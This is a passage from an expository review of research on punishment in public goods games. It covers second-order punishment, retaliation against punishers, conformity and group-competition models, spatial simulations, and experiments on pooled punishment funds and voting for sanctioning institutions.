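In the No Revenge and Full Information treatments, people who punished less than average in the first round received more punishment in the second, after controlling for their own contributions. Denant-Boemont and colleagues interpret this as punishment for failing to punish. However, the measure counts all the punishment a player gave to third parties, regardless of how much the targets had contributed, so it reflects a general failure to punish and not only a failure to punish free riders.

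The effect on cooperation was slight. In the No Revenge treatment, which gives the cleanest test, contributions were only 0.68 tokens higher than in the Baseline. With six groups in each treatment, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2006), in *Can second-order punishment deter perverse punishment?*, studied misdirected punishment rather than the failure to punish. Some players punish high contributors, which discourages contributing, and a second round of punishment might restrain them. According to Denant-Boemont and colleagues, players learned how much of each person's punishment over the past three periods had fallen on people who contributed more than average, less than average or about the average. In every third period they could punish one another on that basis, but they could not tell who had punished them personally.

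People who had punished high contributors were punished most heavily, as a defender of the remedy would hope. But people who had punished low contributors were also punished more than people who had not, the opposite of what the moralists' strategy requires. Second-order free riders were therefore better off not punishing. High contributors were punished less overall, but some of the new second-round punishment was misdirected. Contributions and efficiency rose slightly, but neither change was statistically significant.

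Restraining misdirected punishment could still raise earnings considerably. The working paper *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004) reanalysed earlier experiments with only one round of punishment. In one of them, where players received 10 units per period, the option to punish raised the average contribution from 4.75 to 6.93 but lowered average earnings from 12.85 to 12.52, because punishing and being punished together cost each player 1.64 per period. With a fifth less punishment, earnings would have matched those in the game without it, and about a fifth of the punishment was aimed at high contributors.

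Mathew (2017) calls the evidence for second-order punishment mixed and notes that many subjects, when given the chance to punish second-order free riders, punish the enforcers instead.

### Retaliation against punishers

Cinyabuguma and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using the example of a dozen students who share an old house. A few of them criticise housemates who skip their turn at cleaning, and most of the others quietly approve. The criticism has some effect, but one or two determined slackers react with such hostility that the critics back off, and the students end up making a moderate effort and tolerating some mess.

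Punishing people who do not punish encourages punishment by making it costlier to do nothing, while retaliation against punishers discourages it. In the group of five, fining a defector costs the punisher 0.3, or 1.3 if the defector retaliates with a single fine of 1. Both responses are possible whenever people can react to how others have punished, so experimenters have tried to separate them by controlling what players know and whom they can target.

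The economist Nikos Nikiforakis isolated retaliation in an experiment published in 2008. After a first round of punishment, players learned who had punished them and could punish only those people. Denant-Boemont and colleagues report that this option cancelled nearly all the increase in contributions that punishment had produced.

Their own Revenge Only treatment supports the same conclusion. Contributions averaged 7.21 tokens, less than half the Baseline figure, and players earned 19.94 tokens per period, about what they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Under Full Information, players could use the second round either to take revenge or to punish people who had not punished. Contributions were 4.9 tokens below the Baseline, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The threat of revenge also seems to have discouraged people from punishing.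 Players gave out 1.51 points per period in the Baseline but only 0.46 in the first round under Full Information, even though there were more low contributors to punish.

Hiding the punishers' identities does not entirely prevent retaliation. In the No Revenge treatment, people who had been punished tended to punish whoever had punished others most, apparently guessing that the same players had punished them. Extra rounds also did not help people distinguish just punishment from unjust. With five rounds, players assigned 4.11 points per period, almost three times as many as in the Baseline, and earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished.

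Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, tested whether people are less vindictive when they have to discuss the decision first. The study used 336 students at the University of York. Groups of four players played for 15 periods. In some sessions each player was an individual, and in others each was a team of three who chatted for a minute before every decision. Where punishment was possible, each point spent on it took 3 points from the target, and those who had been punished could then punish their punishers at the same rate.

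Most of the initial punishment was aimed at low contributors. Its targets lost an average of 1.82 points if they had contributed less than their group's average and 0.36 points otherwise. Retaliation depended much less on whether the punisher had been enforcing the norm. People who had punished a low contributor lost an average of 1.87 points to retaliation, and people who had punished someone else lost 2.63, a difference that was not statistically significant. The option to punish and retaliate raised contributions slightly among both individuals and teams, but neither increase was significant.

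The teams' chat logs give some idea of why. Two coders independently recorded the reasons people gave in them. Teams punished in the first round mainly because others had contributed little and this annoyed them. In the retaliation round, only emotional reasons predicted what a team did. Hopfensitz and Reuben (2005) likewise found that anger leads people both to punish free riders and to retaliate. In their experiment, guilt restrained the wish to retaliate and made people cooperate more afterwards, so punishment deterred best when the person punished felt it was deserved.

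### Free riders who pay to punish

All of these remedies are based on the assumption that people need a reason not to leave punishment to others. McEvoy (2012), in *Paying to Punish on a free ride*, examined a setting in which people should have been especially tempted to do so. Players could form a coalition to provide a public good, but they didn't have to join it or, once they had joined, keep to its terms. Members and non-members alike could pay to punish one another.

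The non-members were first-order free riders, but they were as likely as members to punish a member who broke the terms. The free riders in Weber and colleagues' study also paid to punish, and Heckathorn's hypocrites behave similarly.

McEvoy also compared coalitions whose members could credibly enforce the terms themselves with coalitions whose members could not. Non-members punished to the same extent in both cases. If they had been trying to leave enforcement to others, they should have punished less when members could enforce the terms.

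## How groups, neighbours and imitation protect punishers

When defectors are rare, punishers earn only slightly less than cooperators who never punish, so even a weak advantage elsewhere could make up the difference. Theorists have looked for such an advantage in how people learn, competition between groups, coordination among punishers, and who interacts with whom.

### Copying the majority

People copy those who do well, but they also tend to do what most people around them do. Henrich and Boyd call the second habit conformist transmission. In their model, the share *p* of people with a trait, such as punishing defectors, changes in each round of learning by

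Δ*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *α*)*D* + *α*(2*p* − 1)].

Here *D* is the trait's payoff advantage, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and *α* is the weight people give to popularity instead of payoff. The last term is positive when more than half the population has the trait and negative when less than half does, so conformity helps whatever is already common.

Conformity alone is unlikely to sustain contributions. Without punishment, *α* would have to exceed 0.5 to keep contributors common. Henrich and Boyd consider this implausible, because at that weight no new practice could ever spread, however useful. Punishment needs much less help, because when nearly everyone contributes, punishers pay only to fine mistakes. If people make mistakes at rate *e*, groups have *n* members, and a fine of *β* costs the punisher *γ*, conformity keeps the *i*-th level of punishment common when *α* exceeds roughly

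(*eγ*/*β*)(*ne*)^(*i* − 1).

With the payoffs used earlier (*e* = 0.02, *γ* = 0.3, *β* = 1, *n* = 5), the threshold is 0.006 for punishing defectors, 0.0006 for punishing people who don't punish them, and 0.00006 at the third level. Once conformity maintains punishment at one level, self-interest supports the levels below it. If most people fine those who don't fine non-punishers, people gain by fining non-punishers. That makes it worthwhile to fine defectors, which in turn makes it worthwhile to contribute. Each level is a separate trait, so the result, unlike Axelrod's, does not depend on linking the levels.

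In this example the argument needs only one level of punishment, because people who give popularity a weight of just 1 per cent would keep punishing defectors even if nobody ever fined a non-punisher. Needing many levels would be a serious problem, since experiments have found little reliable punishment of non-punishers. The argument is harder to make for large groups, because the thresholds fall quickly only if mistakes are rarer than one per group. In a group of 100 with the same error rate, 87 per cent of rounds contain at least one offence, so punishing costs nearly as much at each level as at the one below.

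The main objection is that conformity protects bad norms equally well. A population in which nobody contributes or punishes is also stable in the model, and Henrich and Boyd accept that conformity cannot explain why groups end up cooperating instead.

People may copy the majority without punishing those who deviate from it. The experiment in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) varied how common cooperation was in a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each player gains by defecting. Participants punished cooperators more when cooperation was common, the opposite of what would be expected if people simply punished unusual behaviour. However, participants' own willingness to cooperate followed the majority, so a population of defectors could still perpetuate itself by imitation.

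### Competition between groups

Henrich and Boyd argue that groups with cooperative norms outcompete groups without them. In 2003 Boyd and Richerson, with the economists Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, published a simulation of this process. *Model 11*, an online tutorial, rebuilds the simulation and shows what happens without some of its parts.

The population consists of 128 groups. One starts with only punishers and the other 127 with only defectors. Contributing costs 0.2 and brings no benefit within the group. In a group of *n*, each punisher pays 0.2/*n* to take 0.8/*n* from each defector. Players then compare themselves with someone else, usually from their own group but 1 per cent of the time from another, and are more likely to copy a player who earned more. Finally, the simulation pairs the groups at random, and each pair has a 1.5 per cent chance of a contest, a rate based on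 estimates of conflict between small-scale societies. If defectors make up shares *d*₁ and *d*₂ of the two groups, the first wins with probability

1/2 + (*d*₂ − *d*₁)/2.

The losing group takes on the winner's mix of strategies. Its members need not die, since they could also disperse and join the winners.

| Version of the simulation | Share of players cooperating, later half of the run |
|---|---|
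| Groups of 4 | 0.84 |
| Groups of 32 | 0.70 |
| Groups of 32, no punishment | 0.10 |
| Groups of 32, no contests | 0.16 |
| Groups of 32, 5 per cent of comparisons with other groups | 0.42 |

Each figure comes from a single run of 2,000 generations, so small differences mean little. The original study averaged ten runs for each setting, with groups of up to 256, and found the same pattern.

Neither punishment nor group competition sustains much cooperation alone. In a group without punishers, a contributor earns 0.2 less than a defector however many others contribute, and contests between groups are too rare to offset that loss. In a group of 32 punishers who each fail to contribute 2 per cent of the time, a punisher spends only about 0.004 per generation on fines. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) uses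 this difference to explain why a modest advantage for cooperative groups can preserve punishers but not unconditional altruists.

Contests favour punishers over cooperators only indirectly, because punishers' groups are better at keeping defectors out. A group of cooperators without defectors fights just as well as a group of punishers. In the run with groups of four, punishers made up only slightly more than half of the contributors, and the rest were second-order free riders.

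Mixing between groups weakens the process because it makes groups more alike, which leaves less variation for contests between them to select. The usual measure of how much groups differ is *F*ST, which *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* (2024) explains as the share of all variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is near 0 if every group contains the same mixture, and near 1 if each group is uniform but differs from the others. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (2020) estimated *F*ST for 49 cultural traits among 759 people. Averaged over the traits, it ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between ethnolinguistic groups, some with several hundred thousand members, but only from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans of the same ethnic group and between territorial sections of the Turkana.

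Competition between whole peoples can therefore act on real differences, but clans may differ very little from one another. This is a problem for the simulation because its groups are far smaller than an ethnolinguistic group.

The random pairing of groups also makes their competition global, whereas real groups often fight their neighbours. *The cancellation effect at the group level* (2020) compared global and local competition in a simple model with groups arranged in a ring, and found that cooperation needs a considerably higher ratio of benefit to cost when competition is local. A successful group that spreads to neighbouring positions soon competes with copies of itself, and gains nothing by defeating them. The paper gives the example of the Enga of Papua New Guinea, whose wars take place within one ethnic group. The survey of 759 people found the smallest cultural differences in this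 kind of setting.

### Waiting until enough others will join

Both explanations work best once punishers are common, because a lone punisher has to fine every defector in the group. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles argue that this is unrealistic. In ethnographic accounts, people gossip first and then punish together if most of the group considers punishment justified.

In their 2010 model, groups of 18 play for 25 rounds on average. At the start, punishers pay to signal that they are willing to punish. They punish only if at least *τ* other members have also signalled; otherwise they defect like everyone else. Non-punishers defect until someone punishes them and contribute from then on. If *m* players punish a defector together, each pays *k*/*m*². A lone punisher would pay *k*, whereas four would pay *k*/16 each, or *k*/4 in total. The rationale is that someone facing a crowd is unlikely to fight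 back.

Suppose *τ* is 3, so punishment requires four punishers. In a group with exactly four, punishment would stop if one withdrew, and the group would lose the benefits of cooperation for the remaining rounds, so each punisher has a selfish reason to take part. In a group with five or more, any one of them could save the cost of punishing without ending punishment. In a group with fewer than four, the punishers have wasted the cost of signalling but don't have to punish anyone.

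As punishers spread, more groups have more punishers than they need, and the average advantage of punishing shrinks to zero. The population settles at a mixture of punishers and non-punishers. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles then added players who contribute when they see enough signals but never punish. These second-order free riders replaced the non-punishers, but the share of punishers stayed about the same. Second-order free riders can persist in this model but cannot take over, because as punishers become scarcer, a larger share of them become indispensable.

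Punishers still have difficulty spreading when they are rare. If groups form at random, a rare punisher usually bears the cost of signalling and finds nobody else willing to punish. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles therefore assume a relatedness of 0.07 within groups, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. If a contribution produces four times what it costs, rare punishers can then invade when *τ* is between 1 and 3. If it produces only twice its cost, they cannot invade at any threshold in the model. With *τ* at 3, groups achieve about two thirds of the gains from cooperation that higher thresholds would allow, but punishers with those higher thresholds cannot invade.

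The signals must also be honest. Otherwise, a player could signal, help to trigger punishment and then leave the punishing to others. The model prevents this by making a signal cost one and a half times as much as a contribution. Grumbling about a neighbour is a much smaller sacrifice, so bluffing might be easy in a real group.

Players can also coordinate to punish people who contribute. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) allowed every possible strategy in their game, including this one. Coordinated punishment of defectors could still emerge, but antisocial and opportunistic players limited its stability.

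There is some evidence that people coordinate punishment. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* (2017) cites field research in which people kept the cost of punishment down by acting together, and Alsobay and colleagues found that punishment raised earnings most when players could communicate. But coordination need not spread the cost. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015), groups tacitly left punishment to their strongest member, even when that person lost money by punishing.

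### Neighbours on a grid

The basic model mixes everyone together, so punishers and second-order free riders meet the same number of defectors. In *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) instead placed players on a square grid. Each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five, one centred on the player and one on each of the four neighbours. Players tend to copy neighbours who earn more. The grid contains defectors, cooperators, punishers, and defectors who punish other defectors.

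In one simulation, the pot multiplier was 4.4 and the fine and the cost of punishing were both 0.1. All four strategies began equally common and scattered at random. After 10 rounds of updating, defectors were the most common. By round 100, cooperators had overtaken them by forming clusters, and the defectors who punish had almost died out. By round 500, cooperators and punishers occupied separate areas with defectors between them. The defectors then took territory from the cooperators while losing territory to the punishers. By round 2,000, no cooperators remained, and punishers held most of the grid alongside a few defectors.

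A punisher's success depends heavily on its position. The model divides the fine and the cost by the number of neighbours, so each act of punishment takes 0.025 from both the punisher and the defector. A defector surrounded by punishers receives 20 fines across its five groups and loses 0.5, while each adjacent punisher shares only two groups with the defector and loses 0.05. A punisher surrounded by defectors loses 0.5, while each adjacent defector loses 0.05. Scattered punishers therefore do badly at first, but clusters of punishers are good at eliminating isolated defectors.

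Occasional defectors help second-order free riders in a well-mixed population, but on the grid defectors invade areas held by free riders more easily than areas held by punishers, so the punishers spread.

If fines are so effective that defectors die out early, punishers and cooperators earn the same, and the borders between them move only by chance. Punishers usually win because they hold more territory when the defectors disappear, but some simulations needed up to 10 million rounds to settle, far more than any human population has had. Occasional random strategy changes speed this up considerably by producing new defectors.

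The result depends on people having a limited set of partners. Punishers also displaced cooperators in groups of up to 25 and on random networks where each player had four fixed partners, so the result does not require a grid. But Helbing and colleagues expect everyone to defect if everyone interacts with everyone else. Defectors also win on the grid if the fine is low relative to the punisher's cost of imposing it and the pot multiplier is small.

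Defectors who punish can also survive if the cost of punishing is very low. With a multiplier of 3.5, a fine of 0.12 and a cost of 0.005, they coexisted with contributing punishers, exploiting their contributions while helping to fine other defectors. They resemble the free riders who paid to punish in laboratory experiments. In *Punish, but not too hard*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) studied each kind of punisher separately and found that a higher fine increased cooperation when the punishers contributed, but could reduce it when they were defectors.

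### Adjusting punishment to local conditions

Punishing has a high cost and little effect for a punisher surrounded by defectors, so punishers might do better by being more severe in some groups than in others. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, tested this on a similar grid with two kinds of punisher. Conventional punishers always impose the same fine. Responsive punishers judge each of their five groups separately, and double both the fine and its cost in any group where at least half the members contribute. Lee and colleagues also tested the reverse rule, under which responsive punishers double the fine where fewer than half contribute.

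With a multiplier of 2.5 and a punishment cost of 0.4, defectors stopped dominating once the fine reached about 0.46 under the first rule and 0.54 under the reverse rule. Just above 0.46, responsive punishers jumped from almost none to about 80 per cent of the population. Under the reverse rule, conventional punishers became dominant instead, and responsive ones almost vanished.

Much of the difference comes from the most a punisher can end up paying. A group of five with a contributing majority has at most two defectors, so doubling the cost of punishing each defector means a punisher pays no more than 1.6, the same as a conventional punisher facing four defectors. Under the reverse rule, a punisher facing four defectors pays 3.2, in a group where punishment is least likely to help.

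The 15 per cent difference between 0.46 and 0.54 compares two ways of varying the fine, although Lee and colleagues describe it as a saving over uniform punishment. It shows that severity works better in cooperative groups than in uncooperative ones, but does not measure how much a population would save by replacing uniform punishment. Part of the gap also depended on the starting arrangement, since the reverse rule needed a fine of only about 0.51 when each strategy began in solid blocks.

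Responsive punishment did not always protect punishers from second-order free riders. With a multiplier of 4, cooperators could survive in clusters without much help. When the cost of punishing was also high, at 0.9, cooperators and defectors each occupied about half the grid, and responsive punishers made up at most about 4 per cent.

Whether strict or graduated fines work better may also depend on whether people have fixed neighbours. *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (2013) modelled players who could contribute any amount. It compared strict fines, which impose the full penalty on anyone who contributes less than a punisher's standard, with graduated fines, which grow with the shortfall. Strict fines produced more cooperation on a grid, where neighbours' standards and contributions rose together, but graduated fines worked better when players met at random.

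## Paying for punishment in advance

The punishers described so far act individually, after somebody has defected. In Toshio Yamagishi's 1986 experiment, the first on punishment in a public goods game, players instead decided whether to pay into a punishment fund before they contributed to the public good, so they paid without knowing whether there would be anyone to punish. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) calls this pool punishment and compares it to paying for a police force, whereas peer punishers take the law into their own hands.

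Yamagishi proposed that people who want everyone to cooperate, but doubt that others will, may pay for a system that makes them. His first subjects were Japanese. He later repeated the experiment with 48 four-person groups of Americans, and the main findings held. The Americans trusted others more than the Japanese did, and cooperated more when there were no sanctions. He had also predicted that the two nationalities would differ in how much they paid towards sanctions, but they did not.

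### Seeing who has not paid

When nobody defects, players cannot tell peer punishers from cooperators who never punish, so they cannot fine those cooperators for failing to punish. If players are instead expected to pay into a punishment fund in advance, they can see who has not paid, even when everyone has contributed to the public good.

Suppose each payer puts *F* into the fund, and every offender loses *B* for each player who paid. If the rules treat non-payment as an offence, a lone non-payer in a group of *m* saves *F* and loses *B*(*m* − 1). Paying is therefore the better choice when

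*B*(*m* − 1) > *F*.

A player who also withholds the contribution *c* saves more, so the fines have to be larger to deter defection as well. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, give the condition for a version of the game in which contributors get nothing back from their own contribution:

*B*(*m* − 1) ≥ *c* + *F*.

In the experiment, the contribution was 1, the fee 0.5 and the fine 1 per payer, so three players were enough. In a group of five where the other four pay the fee, a player who contributes but doesn't pay it saves 0.5 but is fined 4.

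The regress of punishing non-punishers stops here because one fee pays for fining both defectors and non-punishers. A peer punisher can save money by fining only defectors, but a player who pays into the fund has no such option. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, point out that linking the two kinds of punishment makes further levels unnecessary. Axelrod assumed this link in his simulation, whereas a group with a fund can create it by adopting a rule.

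The drawback is that players pay the fee even when there is nobody to punish. In Zhang and colleagues' game, when everyone contributes, each player earns 2 without a fund and 1.5 with one. Peer punishment is much cheaper once people cooperate. If each act of punishment costs 0.5 and players forget to contribute 2 per cent of the time, a peer punisher in a group of five spends 0.04 per round on average. The fund is cheaper only if more than a quarter of the other players defect.

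The fixed fee also makes a fund that fines only defectors especially fragile. Once defection disappears, peer punishers can decline only by drift, but players who pay into the fund still earn 0.5 less than players who contribute but do not pay into it, so selection acts against them immediately.

Even if a fund fines non-payers, its origin still needs explaining. A lone payer among four defectors spends 1.5 on the contribution and the fee and gets nothing back. Each defector receives 0.75 from that contribution and pays a fine of 1, ending with −0.25.

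### How punishers gain a foothold

The option to stay out of the game, which lets cooperation recover after a collapse, also gives punishers a chance to spread. *Via freedom to coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) models how this happens with peer punishment. Its simulated population has 100 players, who form random groups of five. Anyone who stays out earns a safe income of 1. The rest play the public goods game with a multiplier of 3, a fine of 1 and a punishment cost of 0.3. Players tend to copy others who earn more and occasionally switch strategy at random.

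Once defection has driven most players out of the game, a lone contributor finds no partners and earns 1 like everyone else. But when two contributors meet, they earn 2 each, because in a group of two a player gets back 1.5 for each unit contributed. So contributors spread, and groups grow back towards five.

If these contributors do not punish, defectors soon invade and the cycle begins again. If they do punish, defectors can return only through slow drift, so punishers make up most of the population in the long run. When Hauert and colleagues made participation compulsory, defectors eventually took over even if everyone had started as a punisher.

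Fining cooperators who did not punish made little difference. Punishers, cooperators and defectors were rarely all present at once, and without defectors nobody could see who would have refused to punish. The political scientist James Fowler had proposed a model with optional participation in which punishers fined these cooperators even when nobody defected. Hauert and colleagues objected that punishers would then be unable to identify them.

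When punishers could also fine people who stayed out, punishment was more stable once it was common but harder to establish. On balance, punishers did worse, so there was less cooperation.

Sigmund and colleagues added a punishment fund to a similar model. The table gives the long-run share of punishers in a population of 100, in the limiting case where players always copy higher earners and almost never switch at random.

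| Punishment available | No fines for second-order free riders | Fines for second-order free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Peer punishment only | 94% | 94% |
| Fund only | 14% | 100% |
| Both | 95% peer, 0.3% fund | 100% fund |

The figure of 14 per cent, or one seventh, follows from the fixed fee. Payers replace people who stay out as often as ordinary cooperators do, but the first cooperator who does not pay earns more than the payers and replaces them at once. Such a cooperator has no advantage among peer punishers. With fines for non-payment, no other strategy can displace the payers, including peer punishment, because peer punishers do not pay into the fund and are therefore fined.

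This stability lowers earnings. In the simulations, the fee was 0.7, so players in a population where everyone paid it earned 1.3 each, compared with 2 in a population of peer punishers and 1 for staying out of the game. The fund also got started only if participation was optional. When everyone had to play, only defectors survived.

Fixed neighbours helped peer punishers, but a punishment fund in that setting still seems to need to fine people who don't pay into it. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* reports Matjaž Perc's finding that pool punishment lasts in structured populations only if second-order free riders face sanctions too.

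### When leaving affects those who stay

*Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* models people who stay out but may also help or harm the public good. When non-participants receive 1 and have no effect on others, peer punishers become the majority at a pot multiplier of about 2. The multiplier needed falls to about 1.4 if each non-participant adds 1 to the pot and rises to about 3 if each takes 1 away. At a multiplier of 3, harmful non-participants reduce the punishers' long-run share from 86 to 13 per cent, and most of the population stays out.

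Helpful non-participants can be even worse for punishers if the payoff for staying out is low. Patients who use private hospitals are helpful in this sense because they relieve crowding in public ones. If three non-participants each add 1 to the pot in a group with two defectors, the defectors receive 1.5 each without contributing. When the payoff for staying out is only 0.5, people have little reason to stop defecting, so the cycle that lets punishers in breaks down and everyone defects. With non-participants this helpful, punishers can succeed only if the payoff for staying out is more than about 0.6.

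People also cannot opt out of some public goods. Hauert and colleagues give the example of the climate, which affects people whether or not they want to take part in protecting it. Their explanation of how punishment begins does not apply to such goods.

### Do people pay into the fund?

*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested these predictions with groups of five. In each round, players could take €0.40 and stay out, or join a public goods game and choose whether to contribute €0.50. Contributions were worth 3.1 times as much to the group. A peer punisher paid €0.50 to fine one person €1. A player could instead pay €0.50 in advance towards a "police" that fined each offender €1 for every player who had paid.

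Six groups had only peer punishment, six had only the police, and eight had both. After practice games, each group played 10 rounds in which only defectors risked a fine, and then 15 in which contributors who did not support punishment also risked one.

Peer punishment changed little under the new fines. Where only the police were available, few players had paid for them, but most did once non-payers faced a fine. Contributions rose, and earnings fell by about a third. Where both methods were available, most players paid for the police in 87.5 per cent of the last 10 rounds. In those rounds, at most two players in any group used peer punishment.

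Players averaged about €0.51 when the police fined non-payers. The highest average in the experiment was €0.79, and players could have earned €1.05 if everyone had contributed and nobody had punished. Traulsen and colleagues concluded that groups would have gained by replacing the police with peer punishment. But no individual could gain by being the first to stop paying.

The fines for non-payers always came in the later rounds, so experience might account for part of the change, but probably not for most of it, because the groups with only peer punishment went through the same sequence without a similar change. A larger limitation is that the experimenters imposed the fines, so the study did not test whether people would choose to live under them.

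Zhang and colleagues divided 238 students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14, which played for 50 rounds. Before each round, players chose to join a game without punishment, a game with peer punishment or a game with a punishment fund, or to stay out and receive a small sum. In nine of the groups, the fund fined only defectors, while in the other nine it also fined anyone who did not pay into it.

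At first, just over half of the players in each set of groups chose peer punishment, and about a third chose the fund. By round 50, the share choosing the fund had fallen to 19 per cent where it fined only defectors and risen to 63 per cent where it also fined non-payers. Six of the nine groups with the stricter fund settled on it, but none of the groups with the lenient fund did. Three groups of each kind settled on peer punishment.

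Players who joined the game with the lenient fund paid into it in only 54 of 1,149 decisions, compared with 3,155 of 3,174 for the strict fund. Across all the games on offer, players in the groups with the strict fund contributed to the public good in 88 per cent of decisions, against 49 per cent in the other groups.

Peer punishment did better than the theory of second-order free riding would suggest. In the groups with a strict fund, only 9 per cent of decisions in the peer punishment game were to punish, yet this was enough to keep defection down to 16 per cent. Players who punished earned 3.78 units per round, while contributors who left the punishing to them earned 4.77. On average, players earned almost the same in that game as in the game with the strict fund, 4.49 against 4.46. The fund's fixed cost was therefore little disadvantage compared with peer punishment as people actually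 used it.

This comparison favours peer punishment because the rules did not allow players to retaliate or to punish contributors. It also favours the fund, which could not be corrupt. Players did not have to pay to find out who had defected, a cost that matters when a group delegates punishment.

If the fund runs short, somebody has to decide whom to punish first. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* reports experiments on this question with groups of four. Fining non-payers first was critical to cooperation when money for punishment was scarce, but made no difference when it was plentiful. If people cannot be made to pay into the fund, there will soon be no money to punish anyone, including the defectors whom it may seem more natural to punish first.

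### Choosing to fine non-payers

People seldom punish non-punishers themselves, so it is not obvious that they would set up an authority to do so. Hilbe and colleagues studied this choice with 125 students in Kiel, in groups of five. The game resembled Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, but the cost of the authority was mostly fixed, and the players who paid for it shared that cost. With *i* payers and fines for non-payment, each paid a tax of

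€0.05 + €0.50/*i*.

A lone payer therefore owed €0.55, while five payers owed €0.15 each. The authority fined each offence €1 if at least one player paid for it to exist. An authority that fined only defectors cost slightly less.

Without fines for non-payment, each player wants the authority to exist but would prefer somebody else to pay for it. Hilbe and colleagues calculated that self-interested players would each pay with a probability of 25.6 per cent, so in about 23 per cent of rounds nobody would pay and cooperation would fail. Expected earnings would be €0.73 per round, compared with €0.90 if fines led everyone to pay.

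In the experiment, players tried both systems before choosing. Average earnings were €0.63 when only defectors faced fines and €0.86 when non-payers did too, and the share of players who contributed rose from 61 to 97 per cent. Fines for non-payment had lowered earnings in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, where each extra payer added another full fee. Pool punishment therefore need not be wasteful if the cost per person falls as more people pay, as it would for a patrol that costs the same whether two or twenty households support it.

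The players then chose between the two systems for 15 more rounds. In 10 groups, each player made a new choice every round and played only with those who had chosen the same system. The other 15 groups held one secret ballot, whose result bound everyone for all 15 rounds.

Twelve of the 15 groups that voted chose fines for non-payers. Where players chose individually, a majority initially rejected fines in eight of the 10 groups, although all 10 had earned more with them. Support grew from about 20 per cent in the first five rounds to 55 per cent in the last five, but average earnings over the 15 rounds were only €0.64, compared with €0.86 in the groups that voted. In questionnaires, players who chose individually suggested that they had hoped everyone would play fair without an authority, but none of their groups managed this for all 15 rounds.

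Hilbe and colleagues suggest that voting helps because people can bind one another. In the Max Planck Society's *Democracy pays*, Hilbe explains that people will often accept rules if they know everyone else must follow them. But voting also committed players to their choice for much longer, which may have made them think further ahead. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It may also have been too short for individual choice to work, since most of the shift towards the strict fund in Zhang and colleagues' experiment took about 20 rounds.

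Other experiments suggest that who votes, and when, can matter. Kamei and Tabero (2022) found that teams voted for fines high enough to deter defection much more often than individuals did. In *Inherited Institutions* (2019), people cooperated more under a sanctioning system they had voted for than under the same system when the experimenters imposed it. But the vote did not increase cooperation among the next group of players, who inherited the system. A vote may therefore help establish an institution without giving later members any extra reason to support it.

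### Who keeps the institution honest?

A group can also give particular people the power to punish. *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder et al., 2016) reports an experiment in which players could transfer their punishment power to others. Cooperators who did not punish gave their power to players who were willing to use it, and groups sustained cooperation where ordinary peer punishment had failed. But anyone who holds such power, or controls a punishment fund, might use it for private gain. Preventing this takes time and effort, and everyone benefits from an honest authority whether or not they helped monitor it.

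Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2019) argue in *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good* that relying on the state to stop free riding still leaves a second-order free-rider problem. Citizens have to follow public affairs and vote out bad officials, although one person's effort hardly affects the outcome. To study whether people would make that effort, the researchers recruited 480 students at Brown University, who played in groups of 24.

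Each of the 15 main periods had two stages. In the first, players had 40 seconds to solve puzzles, choosing between private puzzles, which earned them points, and civic puzzles, which did not. If ten or fewer civic puzzles were solved, there were no sanctions in the second stage. Each civic puzzle beyond ten raised the chance of sanctions by a thirtieth, until 40 made them certain. In the second stage, players divided 20 tokens between private business and the public sector. The group did best if everyone gave 8 tokens to the public sector, and the sanctions made giving 8 the most profitable choice for each player.

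In the second stage, each player earned 258 points if sanctions were in place and everyone gave 8 tokens, compared with 100 if nobody gave anything. Solving one civic puzzle could therefore raise a player's own expected earnings by at most 158/30, or about 5.3 points. Solving a private puzzle earned 10 points in some sessions and 22 in others, so a self-interested player would never solve a civic one. But a civic puzzle could raise the group's total expected earnings by up to about 126 points, 24 times the solver's own gain.

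In half the sessions, players also belonged to "social circles" of six, whose members could see how many civic puzzles the others had solved and rate one another for it.

| Points forgone per civic puzzle | Social circles | Civic puzzles per period | Periods with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | 28.8 | 61% |
| 10 | no | 25.9 | 43% |
| 22 | yes | 20.4 | 40% |
| 22 | no | 17.0 | 24% |

Without sanctions, contributions to the public sector fell to about 13 per cent of the best level for the group. With sanctions, 85 per cent of players gave exactly 8 tokens. Civic effort did not decline over the 15 periods, although voluntary contributions in public goods experiments nearly always do.

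Kamei and colleagues attribute this to a "leverage effect". In the cheaper version, solving two civic puzzles costs a player 20 points. If everyone solved two, sanctions would be certain and each player could gain 158 points in the second stage. Players who compare these totals may think the puzzles are worth solving, even though each would earn more by leaving them to others. Oliver had made a similar point about selective incentives.

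However, the effort was often too small to establish sanctions, which were in place in only 42 per cent of the main periods overall. Players also solved fewer civic puzzles when the puzzles were more expensive. Because the sanctions worked perfectly whenever they existed, the experiment tested only whether people would help to create an honest authority, not whether they would prevent it from becoming corrupt.

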